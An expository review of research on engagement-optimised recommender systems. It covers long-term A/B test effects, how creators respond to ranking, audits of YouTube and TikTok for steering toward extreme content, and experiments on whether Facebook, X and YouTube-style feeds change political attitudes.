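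Feeds like B seem to be uncommon. The workshop's participants mostly thought it rare for a positive effect to turn negative over time, and believed that published work exaggerates the problem because reversals are more interesting to read about. At Netflix, an analysis of 200 A/B tests found that the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95 per cent of cases. This is good evidence against assuming that short tests usually mislead. It is weaker evidence about very slow effects, since feed B would still be ahead at two months, with about 32 minutes a day. Agreement on which version to launch is also not evidence about effects on sleep or political attitudes. Sigerson and colleagues note that systematic evidence is scarce, partly because few companies keep many tests running for long.

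The known reversals between short-term and long-term effects often involve content quality, which also worries critics of watch time. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes a Facebook experiment that removed several quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users. The terms that mattered most penalised clickbait and pages built to carry advertisements. After a month, these users were more active on most measures and saw about 0.4 per cent more items. After two years, they were less active than other users. YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos lowered watch time by 0.5 per cent after three weeks but eventually raised it. A company that judged either change only by a short test of activity would have made the wrong choice.

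A loss can build slowly even if no user grows tired of the feed. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (Ma, 2024) models a platform where new users keep arriving and some existing users leave in each period. In its simulation, a new algorithm raises the quality score of recommendations by 75 per cent for users whom the old one served badly, and lowers it by 6.25 per cent for users whom the old one served well.

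Ma's formulas imply that departures fall by about 3 per cent in the first period, so a one-period test shows a success. The total number of users rises for two periods, then declines, returning to its old level by about the seventh and eventually settling about 3.5 per cent below it. Well-served users stay for a long time and make up most of the audience, so a small increase in their departure rate takes many periods to show its full effect. The gain among less well-served users appears sooner because they come and go quickly.

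### Effects that reach both groups

An A/B test measures the difference between two groups, so anything that affects both equally cancels out. Suppose a new ranking rewards angry videos, creators make more of them, and the average satisfaction score among all users falls from 70 to 65. Both groups score 65, so the test shows no effect. The right comparison would be with a platform that had never introduced the ranking, where satisfaction would still be 70, but neither group in the test uses such a platform.

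A small test can also miss how creators respond to a new ranking. If only 1 per cent of users get it, creators' audiences hardly change, so creators have little reason to make anything different. They respond after the platform has ended the test and launched the ranking for everyone.

Effects can also spread between experimental groups through shared training data. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) explains that when two algorithms train on pooled data, the control algorithm learns partly from what the other showed its users. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a field experiment on a content platform, points out that this sharing pulls the control group's recommendations toward the new policy. The measured difference is then too small.

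Some platforms have designed tests to detect the effect on creators. Kwai, a short-video app with more than 100 million users and 10 million creators, sometimes splits its users and creators into two groups and shows users only videos by creators in their own group, according to *Creator-Side Recommender System* (2025). The company can then compare how the two sets of creators respond. Such a test would not isolate a shift in public debate, because people from both groups talk to one another, read the same newspapers and vote in the same elections.

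Running a test for longer does not solve the problem either. Several platforms have kept some users on a roughly chronological feed (posts from followed accounts, newest first) for months or years. Cunningham and colleagues note that these experiments measured effects only on viewers, not on their friends or the people who make the content.

### How creators respond to ranking

The best-documented case comes from internal Facebook documents. In January 2018 the company announced that it would rank posts by "meaningful social interactions". Hagey and Horwitz (2021) report in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* that the system gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction and thirty for a significant comment. In autumn 2018, BuzzFeed's chief executive complained that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". In April 2019, two Facebook researchers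 wrote that a Polish party's social media team estimated that its negative posts had risen from half of the total to 80 per cent, and explicitly attributed the shift to the new ranking. Parties in Spain, Taiwan and India had similar complaints.

Facebook's tests in August 2018 showed that the change slowed a decline in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. But comparing two groups of users could not reveal the shift in what parties and publishers posted.

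The Polish figure is one team's estimate of its own behaviour, and politicians have reasons to blame an algorithm for their tone. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* quotes outside researchers who could not establish, without seeing the algorithm, what caused a shift in engagement with American parties' posts in 2018. Facebook was also rewarding comments and reshares rather than watch time, and the time people spent on the site fell. The case shows that some professional creators probably adapt quickly to a ranking, but a watch-time ranking may change their posts in different ways.

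On YouTube, the ranking seems to have led creators to make longer videos. Digiday's *Creators are making longer videos to cater to the YouTube algorithm* quotes a video network executive who called 10 to 16 minutes the "sweet spot". Longer videos could also carry more advertisements, so the ranking may not have been the main reason. Kerkhof (2024), in *Advertising and Content Differentiation*, studied more than 15,000 German YouTubers after a 2015 change made it easier to put several advertising breaks in one video. Those who could show more advertisements cut their mainstream content by about 20 percentage points and moved into niche subjects. This response to a payment incentive gave viewers more variety, so creators' adaptation isn't always a loss for the public.

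Attention alone can lead people to post more. Srinivasan (2023) used data on two billion posts on Reddit, a discussion site, and a sample from TikTok, and found that people whose posts go viral more than double their rate of posting for a month. But when Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak (2023) showed some Twitter users' posts to more people in a field experiment, most of those users did not significantly change their behaviour, while a minority posted much more. Both studies concern how much people post, which is easier to measure than whether they change what they post.

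Theoretical work suggests that creators could change the content itself in response to what a platform rewards. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024) models creators who compete for engagement by improving their work or by using tricks. Quality and tricks tend to rise together in the model, as they did in data from Twitter. Under some conditions in the model, users end up worse off than they would with random recommendations. *CHASE* (2026) simulated 20 rounds in which creators rewrote documents to suit a fixed ranking by a language model. Over the rounds, the features that the ranking rewarded became a poorer guide to independently judged quality, which is an example of Goodhart's law. However, the simulation concerned AI search, not a video feed.

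*Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms* (2024) models a recommender tuned only to viewers' satisfaction and finds that it can discourage creators from producing, which later reduces engagement. A platform that switched from watch time to satisfaction would therefore still need to measure creators' behaviour.

### Would users simply leave?

One objection to all three arguments is that a platform that makes its users worse off will lose them. In a training video about the 2018 change, a Facebook employee said, "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them". If so, a company that cares about future revenue already has a reason to avoid slow harms, and companies that cause such harms will lose users to competitors.

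This argument has some force when users notice that a feed has become worse and can easily go elsewhere. Facebook's two-year experiment fits it, since people who saw more clickbait eventually used the site less. But the drop in use took longer to appear than most tests last, so it could only influence a company willing to wait for the result.

Being able to leave also protects users less than it may seem. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, a user leaves only when the net value of a visit falls to zero. With the starting values in the table above, a platform could make its feed more moreish until sessions lasted almost 30 items instead of 10, and users would keep coming back even as the value of a visit fell from 20 to almost nothing. If a rival doubled the value of users' alternatives, W, from 1 to 2, they would leave once sessions reached 15 items, but a rival with an equally moreish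 feed might not raise W at all.

Habit weakens the protection further. The model assumes that the reflective self decides whether to open the app, but if opening it has become automatic, people may keep visiting a feed that leaves them worse off. They may also not connect a gradual loss of sleep or concentration with the app. And they may see nothing to complain about if the feed has changed what they want, a possibility examined in a later section.

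Network effects, which make a service more valuable to each person when others use it, can keep people on an app even after they notice that it harms them. Suppose each member of a group of friends gets 10 units of value from keeping in touch on an app and loses 4 to its feed. Anyone who left alone would give up 10 units to avoid losing 4, so everybody stays, even though they would all be better off moving together to an app with a harmless feed. This applies more to social networks than to video apps, where many people watch strangers and can find similar videos elsewhere.

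Users leaving a platform does least to limit harm to third parties, because the users who cause or enjoy that harm have no reason to leave. Advertisers or regulators may put pressure on the company, but it gets no warning from viewers' behaviour. Hagey and Horwitz report that some European parties told Facebook they had changed their policy positions to do better under the 2018 ranking. Those positions also affect voters who have never had a Facebook account and so cannot respond by leaving.

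## Do audits show that recommenders steer people towards extreme or harmful content?

The best-known charge against YouTube's recommender is that it leads people, one video at a time, to more and more extreme material, a path critics call a "rabbit hole". The suspected cause is that extreme videos hold people for longer. If they do, a system that ranks by predicted watch time will recommend more of them. In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote that YouTube's recommender "may be one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist*, cite her charge alongside YouTube's estimate that recommendations account for 70 per cent of watch time.

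Researchers have used audits to test whether recommenders steer people towards extreme or harmful content. An audit tests what a recommender shows from the outside, without access to its code. It measures exposure, meaning what a platform offers people or what they watch. It can't show whether anyone's beliefs changed as a result, which the next section covers.

### Five ways to audit a recommender

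Only social scientists who work for YouTube can use its records of what users do, as *Exploring YouTube's Recommendation System in the Context of COVID-19 Vaccines* points out. Outside researchers first worked around this by using accounts with no viewing history. Later they built sock puppets, which are automated accounts that imitate users, and gave each one a history. Others persuaded real people to share their data.

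| Design | What it records | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Crawl of recommendation links | Where the links beside a video or channel lead | Whether anyone follows them, and what a user with a history would see |
| Sock puppets | What the platform offers an account with a chosen history | What a person with that history would choose |
| Browsing records | What real people watched and which page they came from | Which recommendations they ignored |
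| Donated data | What volunteers watched or saw, sometimes on their phones | Whether volunteers resemble other users |
| Counterfactual bots | How a person's viewing differs from that of a bot with the same history that follows recommendations | How the person came by their tastes |

The first four designs don't measure what people would watch without recommendations, which researchers need to know to estimate the recommender's effect. Suppose 30 per cent of the videos YouTube recommends to someone are far-right. If that person would pick far-right videos 60 per cent of the time on their own, following the recommendations would halve the share of far-right videos they watch.

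### Links and commenters

In *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2019), Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues carried out what they believed was the first large audit of radicalisation on the platform. They sorted political channels into three groups. The "Intellectual Dark Web" is a loose set of academics and podcast hosts who discuss contested subjects such as race and IQ. The "alt-lite" consists of right-wing activists who deny being white supremacists but often flirt with white supremacist ideas. The "alt-right" openly supports those ideas. The researchers compared these groups with large news and magazine channels.

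The researchers could not see who had watched these channels, so they used more than 72 million comments as a record of the audience. Among people who in 2017 had commented only on Intellectual Dark Web or alt-lite channels, and whom the researchers could still trace, about 12 per cent went on to comment on an alt-right video, compared with about 5 per cent of people who had started out on the news and magazine channels. Of the people commenting on alt-right videos in 2018, roughly 40 per cent had earlier commented only on the two milder groups.

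People were therefore moving in the direction critics feared, but comments don't show how someone reached a video. They may have followed a recommendation or a friend's link, or searched for a guest they had seen on another show.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues collected more than two million YouTube recommendations between May and July 2019 and simulated users who clicked on them at random. About 4 per cent of the simulated users who started from an alt-lite channel and followed YouTube's lists of related channels came across an alt-right channel within five steps. Among those who followed video recommendations instead, only about 0.05 per cent did. The second figure is probably too high, because more than three-quarters of the video links led outside the sample and the simulation ignored them. The researchers also collected only the recommendations YouTube gives to a visitor without a history,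 so they declined to make bold claims about the recommender's role.

### What people watched

*Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2020) had better evidence of what people watched. It used desktop browsing logs from a representative panel of Americans, collected by Nielsen, an audience-measurement company. Between January 2016 and December 2019, 309,813 panel members visited YouTube and watched about 21 million videos. The researchers labelled 974 political channels, including a far-right group and an "anti-woke" group that included most of the Intellectual Dark Web.

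Hosseinmardi and colleagues found little sign that YouTube's recommendations were driving people to the far right. If they were, most far-right views should follow another YouTube video, but only 36 per cent did, compared with 40 per cent of views of left-leaning channels. Viewers should also watch more far-right videos as a session goes on, but in sessions of at least 20 videos, these were spread almost evenly, with slightly more near the start. Finally, viewers' taste for such material should be stronger on YouTube than elsewhere, but YouTube's far-right audience was also about three times as likely as the average user to visit far-right news sites.

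The 36 per cent figure understates the recommender's possible role because YouTube also personalises its homepage, which came before another 8 per cent of far-right views. Recommendations may therefore have contributed to 44 per cent of far-right views. The equivalent figure for left-leaning channels is 51 per cent, so recommendations may have contributed to no more of far-right viewing than of ordinary political viewing.

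Looking for drift within a session is also a poor way to detect a slow effect, since someone could change over months even if no visit ended on a more extreme video than it began with. The monthly figures are more useful. In a typical month, about 2 per cent of people who mainly watched anti-woke channels switched to mainly watching far-right ones, while 6 per cent of the far-right audience moved the other way. The far-right audience shrank slightly after late 2016, although far-right channels' share of all viewing time rose from 0.17 to 0.30 per cent. The share for anti-woke channels grew much faster, from 0.31 to 1.02 per cent. The records can't show how much of that growth came from recommendations.

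### What YouTube offers a sock puppet

In *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (2023), Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues examined the recommendations that browsing records miss. They trained 100,000 sock puppets, each of which watched 100 videos from one of five political groups, ranging from very left to very right. Each puppet then recorded its homepage and followed the "up next" recommendation for up to 20 videos.

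To place a video on the political scale, the researchers looked at the Twitter users who had posted it and counted the well-known partisan accounts those users followed. If R of these accounts are right-wing and L are left-wing, the video's slant is

(R − L)/(R + L).

A video whose sharers follow 90 right-wing accounts and 10 left-wing ones scores +0.8, close to the maximum of +1.

YouTube clearly personalised its recommendations. The first video on the homepage came from the puppet's own group 58 per cent of the time for very-left puppets and 65.5 per cent for very-right ones. But the videos hardly became more extreme along the trail. The average slant of matching videos went from −0.75 to −0.79 for very-left puppets and from +0.77 to +0.79 for very-right ones. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?*, a preprint by Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues (2022), had described similarly small shifts as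 a move to "increasingly radical" videos. The published version no longer treats such shifts as meaningful.

The audit does report that very-right puppets encountered 37 per cent more very-right videos at the end of the trail than at its randomly chosen start. However, the increase was already 70 per cent after one step, so most of it seems to come from YouTube matching the puppet's tastes straight away.

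Haroon and colleagues also counted recommendations to 4,150 channels that earlier researchers had listed as problematic. These channels made up 1.2 per cent of recommendations at the first step and 2.5 per cent at the tenth, yet 36 per cent of puppets encountered at least one. The second figure can be so much higher because each puppet gets many recommendations. If each of 20 videos has a 2 per cent chance of coming from such a channel, the chance of encountering at least one is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 per cent. How worrying this is depends on the list, which includes QAnon and white nationalist channels but also socialists, religious conservatives and the Intellectual Dark Web, a group in which Horta Ribeiro and colleagues placed the podcaster Joe Rogan.

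Audits also conflict on which political side YouTube favours. Haroon and colleagues found a tilt to the right, while *YouTube’s recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, an audit with 360 bots, reports a tilt to the left. Those bots had their own Google accounts, whereas Haroon and colleagues’ 100,000 puppets were not logged in, and the two teams classified political videos differently. Either difference could help explain the conflicting results.

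### What YouTube offers real people

Chen and colleagues recruited 1,181 Americans who installed a browser extension that recorded each video they watched and the recommendations shown beside it between July and December 2020. They used lists from academics, journalists and campaign groups to classify 322 channels as "alternative" and 290 as "extremist". About 15 per cent of participants watched at least one video from an alternative channel, and 6 per cent watched one from an extremist channel.

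Earlier arguments about rabbit holes rarely defined the term. Chen and colleagues set four conditions for a rabbit hole and counted how many people and video visits remained as they added each one.

| Condition | Participants | Video visits |
|---|---|---|
| The person follows a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 7.3% | 0.17% |
| The recommendation leads to a more extreme type of channel | 5.4% | 0.07% |
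| The person does not subscribe to that channel | 4.7% | 0.02% |
| The person subscribes to no channel of that type | 3.0% | 0.01% |

Only 1 per cent of participants met all four conditions for an extremist channel. The last two conditions help to find people whom YouTube surprised with such videos, but they also exclude some of what critics care about. Someone who follows one recommendation, likes the channel and subscribes will be counted once and not again, however much they go on to watch. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* similarly notes that subscriptions show that people want these channels, but recommendations may have introduced people to them. Chen and colleagues treat their counts as a lower bound.

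### Bots that copy real people

None of these studies could compare what a person watched with what the same person would have watched by following recommendations. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment designed to make this comparison.

1. They took viewing histories of 120 videos each from a Nielsen panel of 87,988 people, recorded between October 2021 and December 2022. They chose 125 histories, of which 32 belonged to viewers of mostly centrist news and 93 to viewers of varying amounts of far-right news.
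2. In early 2023, four logged-in bots each watched the first 60 videos of a history in order, so YouTube had the same information about all four.
3. One bot went on copying the person for the other 60 videos. The second bot always took the top recommendation beside the current video, the third picked at random from that sidebar, and the fourth picked at random from the homepage.
4. The researchers scored how partisan the later videos were and subtracted each rule-following bot's score from the copying bot's score.

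Suppose the copying bot averages +0.20 on a scale where higher numbers are further right, and the bot that takes the top recommendation averages +0.05. The difference of 0.15 means that the person being copied chose more partisan videos than YouTube would have chosen for them. If the second bot had averaged +0.30, the difference would be −0.10, which would be evidence that the recommender pushes people to the right.

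The differences were positive on average for all three rules. They were largest for the homepage and grew with the number of far-right videos in the first half of the history. There was little difference for centrist viewers. The results were similar for far-left viewers, and when the researchers subscribed the bots to the channels that the heaviest far-right viewers visited most.

In the earlier browsing records, people who watched several far-right videos in one session tended to watch more of them afterwards. The bots also helped test whether this happened because YouTube responded by recommending more such videos. After these bursts of viewing, the bots that followed recommendations generally still saw videos that were less partisan than those the people had chosen, which suggests that the bursts reflected a change in the people's interests.

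A second experiment tested how quickly YouTube adjusts when someone loses interest in far-right videos. A bot watched 30 videos from a far-right history, then switched to a centrist viewer's history. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 more videos, but a few were still on the homepage after 90. The homepage took longer to change if the bot had first watched 120 far-right videos.

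Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that the recommender has, if anything, a moderating role. This is good evidence against the idea that letting YouTube choose videos leads to extremism, but the comparison is narrower than "moderating" suggests. The people whose viewing was copied had also been using YouTube's recommendations, which may have helped to form their tastes. The experiment therefore compares normal use with complete reliance on the recommender, rather than YouTube with and without a recommender. Any system that mixes in popular videos will also look moderate next to someone who watches little except far-right channels.

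The bots also went through months of viewing in two or three days, and watched each video for only half as long as the real people had, up to a maximum of ten minutes. The researchers doubt that this changed the recommendations much but couldn't rule it out.

### Why the findings differ

Yesilada and Lewandowsky's *Systematic review* (2022) counted seven studies of YouTube and extremist content, six of which implicated the recommender. Much of the apparent conflict between those six and later studies of real viewers and counterfactual bots comes from differences in what each team measured.

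One study in the review found that users could get from an anti-extremist video to an extremist one in two clicks, but this does not show how many people do so. Chen and colleagues compared the recommendations participants saw with those they followed. When participants were watching an extremist channel, 54 per cent of the recommendations they saw led to alternative or extremist channels, as did 74 per cent of those they followed. They therefore chose these videos more often than if they had picked recommendations at random. Such recommendations were very rare on mainstream news and non-political videos, which made up 97 per cent of viewing.

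A sock puppet that accepts every recommendation behaves like a viewer who leaves autoplay running. Real people can turn down an extreme video or go looking for one, so the amount of extreme content they see may be higher or lower than the puppet's.

Averages also hide the heaviest viewers of extremist content, who matter most here. In the study by Chen and colleagues, 0.6 per cent of participants accounted for 80 per cent of the time spent on extremist channels. That is about seven people in a sample of 1,181, too few to establish how such viewers usually start. The counterfactual-bot study oversampled far-right viewers, but its most extreme group contained only 17 histories. A low rate can still mean many people. YouTube has more than 250 million active users in the United States, and if 3 per cent of them had an experience that met all four of Chen and colleagues' conditions, that would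 be about 7.5 million people.

The biggest gap in the evidence is the period before 2019. That January, YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules. It later claimed that watch time from recommendations of these videos had fallen by 50 per cent, and by the end of the year it claimed a 70 per cent fall for recommendations from channels that viewers did not subscribe to. Chen and colleagues note that nobody had independently checked these claims against data on users' behaviour.

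The sock-puppet, browser-extension and counterfactual-bot studies all tested YouTube after this change, and even the recommendations that Horta Ribeiro and colleagues collected date from months after the announcement. The Nielsen browsing records go back to 2016 but contain no recommendations. Someone YouTube radicalised in 2017 would appear in the 2020 data as a subscriber with settled tastes. The critics of 2018 may have been right about the system they described, but outsiders can no longer rebuild it to check.

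Future recommenders could also behave differently, depending on the objective they are given. In *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) sum up recent audits of YouTube as finding no extremist rabbit holes and only very mild ideological narrowing. They then used three language models to reorder the sidebar recommendations recorded by the counterfactual bots to suit each viewer's recent history. Two of the models moved conspiratorial or extreme videos up the list for people who had already watched some. When instructed to broaden the mix and demote such videos, all three placed far fewer of them near the top. The labels were rough, since human reviewers agreed with the classifier on only 62 per cent of the videos it flagged.

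### TikTok and other short-video feeds

The methods developed for YouTube transfer only partly to short-video apps. People mostly use these apps on phones, which desktop browsing records miss, so researchers depend more on volunteers who download and donate their viewing histories. Because each video starts automatically, researchers also have to simulate a sock puppet's tastes largely through how long it watches.

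*Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* reports a Republican skew in the feeds of bots. It measures skew as the share of videos aligned with Republicans minus the share aligned with Democrats, so a feed with 40 per cent Republican-aligned videos and 25 per cent Democratic-aligned videos would have a skew of 15 points. The skew could have arisen simply because Republican videos were more popular. To test this, the researchers modelled the feeds that TikTok would produce if it chose videos only by visible engagement, such as views, likes, comments, shares and the channel's follower count, and compared the predicted skew with the real one.

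This check is useful, but the measures it lists do not include watch time. If Republican videos held viewers longer, a feed that ranked by watch time could favour them without any political intent, and models built on likes and shares could fail to capture this effect. A partisan skew is also not the same as a skew towards extreme or harmful content.

Mental-health and body-image videos are harder to audit than political ones. A bot that poses as a teenager and lingers on dieting videos will probably get more of them, just as a bot that lingers on cooking videos will get more cooking. To show steering, an audit would have to find that the feed moves from ordinary exercise advice to extreme weight loss, or that it responds to interest in dieting with more videos than it does to the same amount of interest in another subject. Researchers would also have to separate videos that encourage self-harm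 from those that help people recover, though both often use the same words. They would need to know how long real teenagers linger, too, because a bot that watches every sad video to the end may not behave like any of them.

The YouTube studies can't fill this gap. They measured political channels, mostly through desktop browsing, so their reassuring results shouldn't be carried over to teenagers watching short videos on their phones. (A later section covers the European Commission's findings on TikTok.)

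### How much of this is due to watch time?

None of these audits isolates the effect of watch time. The 100,000 sock puppets watched every training video for 30 seconds, so YouTube had no differences in viewing time to learn from. Haroon and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the effect of watching more or less of a video. The counterfactual bots varied their viewing times, but during the learning phase all the bots copying a given person varied them in the same way.

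A cleaner test would use two bots that see the same videos and differ only in how long they stay on the extreme ones. This would show how watch time affects YouTube's estimate of a user's interests, but not what YouTube's recommender is built to maximise. A system built to maximise likes, for example, could still use past watch time to predict what someone will like. Only the platform can change what the system maximises. Outsiders can compare whole feeds for the same person, as Milli and colleagues did with Twitter's engagement-based and chronological feeds (discussed in a later section), but an engagement-based feed combines many signals, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of maximising watch time.

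Some indirect evidence suggests that watch time could favour such videos. In the Nielsen browsing records, the median viewing of a far-right video rose from two minutes in 2016 to three in 2019. Viewings of anti-woke videos roughly doubled in length, becoming longer than those of left-leaning and centrist videos. These findings seem to conflict with Goodrow's claim that borderline videos are no more engaging than others, although the categories differ and he was describing an average.

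But most of the people in those records had chosen the videos, and other people may stop watching the same videos much sooner. A recommender that predicts watch time separately for each person should therefore show these videos mainly to people who already like them. Chen and colleagues observed roughly that pattern. The 6 per cent of participants who subscribed to an alternative channel received 53 per cent of all recommendations to such channels. A recommender that maximised clicks, likes or survey scores would probably produce a similar pattern.

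## Do feed algorithms change political attitudes?

Audits record what people see, but someone can watch many partisan videos without changing their opinions. To test whether a feed changes opinions, researchers give similar people different feeds and survey them afterwards. Some have switched a platform's algorithm on or off, while others have left it running and changed particular items in the feed.

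The answer may depend on which attitude researchers measure. Surveys cover policy issues such as gun control, events in the news, and which party a person supports. To measure affective polarisation, researchers often use a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Party loyalty rarely changes within a few weeks, but opinions about recent events may be easier to change.

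### Switching the algorithm off

The largest test took place during the 2020 US election, when academics worked with Meta. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months while others kept the usual algorithm. More than 20,000 consenting users took part on each platform.

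People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw fewer uncivil posts and more posts from moderate friends. Guess and colleagues still detected no effect on polarisation or other political attitudes. The same collaboration ran two further experiments, one reducing posts from like-minded sources and the other reducing reshared posts. Neither changed attitudes, according to *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, the Niskanen Center's interview with Guess.

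In a 2024 letter to *Science*, which had published the study, Bagchi and colleagues questioned the comparison with Meta's usual algorithm. They argued that Meta had temporarily changed its ranking after the election to limit false claims about voter fraud, and that these emergency measures reduced misinformation in the algorithmic feed. If so, the chronological feed may have looked untrustworthy only in comparison with an algorithm that was unusually strict at the time. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) cite the letter in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* when they warn that a platform can change its algorithm during a study without the researchers knowing.

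The letter's objection mainly concerns what people saw. It also matters for the attitude results, because during part of the study Guess and colleagues were comparing a chronological feed with Meta's emergency ranking, not its ordinary one. The ordinary ranking might have affected attitudes more, but the letter doesn't show that it would have.

The participants had also been using Meta's algorithm before the study began, many of them for years. If the algorithm had changed their opinions, three months without it might not change them back.

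### Switching the algorithm on

Gauthier and colleagues tested both directions on X. The platform let users choose between an algorithmic feed ("For you") and a chronological one ("Following"), so they could run the experiment without X's help. They recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned each to one of the feeds, and paid them to stay on it. The average participant spent seven weeks in the study between July and September 2023, and 4,965 people completed the final survey.

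Before the study, 76 per cent of participants had used the algorithmic feed, which was X's default. Random assignment therefore produced four groups, two that kept their existing feed and two that switched, one in each direction.

| Final result | Stayed chronological | Algorithm switched on | Stayed algorithmic | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
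| Shared Republicans' policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Considered the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

The differences between the first two groups are statistically significant in every row, and none of the differences between the last two are. Gauthier and colleagues also combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations to the right on this index, enough to take someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th.

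Switching the feed algorithm off moved people by only 0.02 standard deviations, also to the right. The reported figures imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to +0.06, so the experiment was precise enough to rule out a full reversal, which would have been −0.12.

Party support and affective polarisation did not change in either direction. The shift in opinions seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed, but the sample was too small to test this reliably.

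To see what might have caused the shift, the researchers asked participants to run a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. News organisations supplied 27 per cent of posts in the chronological feed but only 11 per cent in the algorithmic one. The share from political activists was higher in the algorithmic feed, at 27 per cent compared with 22 per cent. The political tilt differed modestly between the feeds. Conservative posts rose from 14.6 per cent in the chronological feed to 17.1 per cent in the algorithmic one, and liberal posts from 32 to 33 per cent, so even the algorithmic feed contained almost twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones.

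### Why switching it off may not undo the effect

Gauthier and colleagues think the algorithm's influence lasts because it changes which accounts people follow. Those who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative activists, but not liberal accounts or news outlets.

A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, so accounts followed while using the algorithmic feed still affect what the user sees after leaving it. The researchers compared what people would see in their chronological feeds at the end of the study. Conservative accounts supplied about 15% of posts for people who had stayed on the chronological feed throughout, and about 24% for those who had spent seven weeks on the algorithmic feed. If the second group switched back, they would lose the posts that X had picked for them from strangers but keep seeing the activists they had started to follow.

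Suppose an experiment begins after everyone has used the algorithm for years, and both groups already follow the activists it introduced them to. One group switches to a chronological feed, still sees those activists, and gives much the same survey answers as the other group. The researchers find no effect, even though the algorithm had already changed both groups' opinions. Studies that only switch an algorithm off test whether its effects fade within the study period, so they can't distinguish a lasting effect from no effect.

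The results in the table fit this explanation. After seven weeks, people who had switched the algorithm on answered similarly to long-standing users of the algorithmic feed, as if those users had gone through the same shift earlier. This comparison is weaker than the others because the two groups had originally chosen different feeds.

The same problem affects the contrast between switching the algorithm on and switching it off. People who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, better educated and more interested in news. The contrast remained when the researchers reweighted the groups to match on these traits, but they acknowledge that an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could still explain part of it. A more direct test would switch the algorithm on for a random group, switch it off again, and check whether opinions returned to where they began. Removing the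 newly followed accounts for half of that group would show how much those accounts matter.

Gauthier and colleagues point to some indirect support from studies that paid people to leave Facebook. In one 2018 study, leaving reduced political polarisation. Leaving removes both the algorithm and the followed accounts, but it also removes friends' posts, groups and everything else on the site.

It is uncertain how far the explanation extends to other platforms. Many people's Facebook connections are friends and relatives they would have added anyway. Video apps rely less on followed accounts, but a recommender could still prolong an early influence by learning from viewing history.

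The direction of the shift may also be specific to X. Elon Musk had owned the platform for more than six months by the time of the experiment, and the researchers note that the results may depend on an owner's preferences. But an earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content in 2016, long before he bought the company. Neither study shows whether conservative posts did well because they attracted more engagement or for some other reason.

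Whether moving to the right counts as harm depends on a person's politics. The experiment shows that a feed can change opinions about a war or a criminal investigation, an effect that X's ranking score does not measure.

### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

X and Facebook mostly show posts. To test a video recommender, the political scientist Naijia Liu and a team from several universities built a site that looked and worked like YouTube. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* reports four experiments on the site, with 8,883 people in total.

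Three of the experiments tested a "filter bubble", in which the recommender mostly offers people videos that agree with the one they have just watched. The first was about gun control and the other two were about the minimum wage. Each participant began with a political video. Liberals and conservatives saw one they were likely to agree with, and moderates saw one from a randomly chosen side. Participants then chose the next video from a list of four, up to four times. The balanced version of the site offered two videos from each side. The slanted version offered three from the same side as the last video and one from the other.

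The slanted lists changed what people watched. Liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often, and conservatives chose them 12 points less often. Their opinions hardly changed. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), the experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04. The only clear effects came from one of the minimum-wage experiments, where slanted lists moved conservatives to the right by 0.03 and moderates who had started with a conservative video by 0.05.

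The average session lasted only 23 minutes, but that was long enough for videos to influence people. Moderates' opinions on the copied site depended on whether their opening video was liberal or conservative. To address the objection that the sessions were too short, the researchers also reviewed ten years of comparable experiments in the journal that published theirs. The median exposure was 101 seconds, and many of those studies still found strong effects.

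However, the slanted lists gave people only a little more one-sided material. A change of 6 to 12 percentage points over four choices is about a quarter to a half of one video per person. The experiments are good evidence that tilting each list by one video has little effect in a single sitting, but much weaker evidence about the effect of watching one-sided videos every evening.

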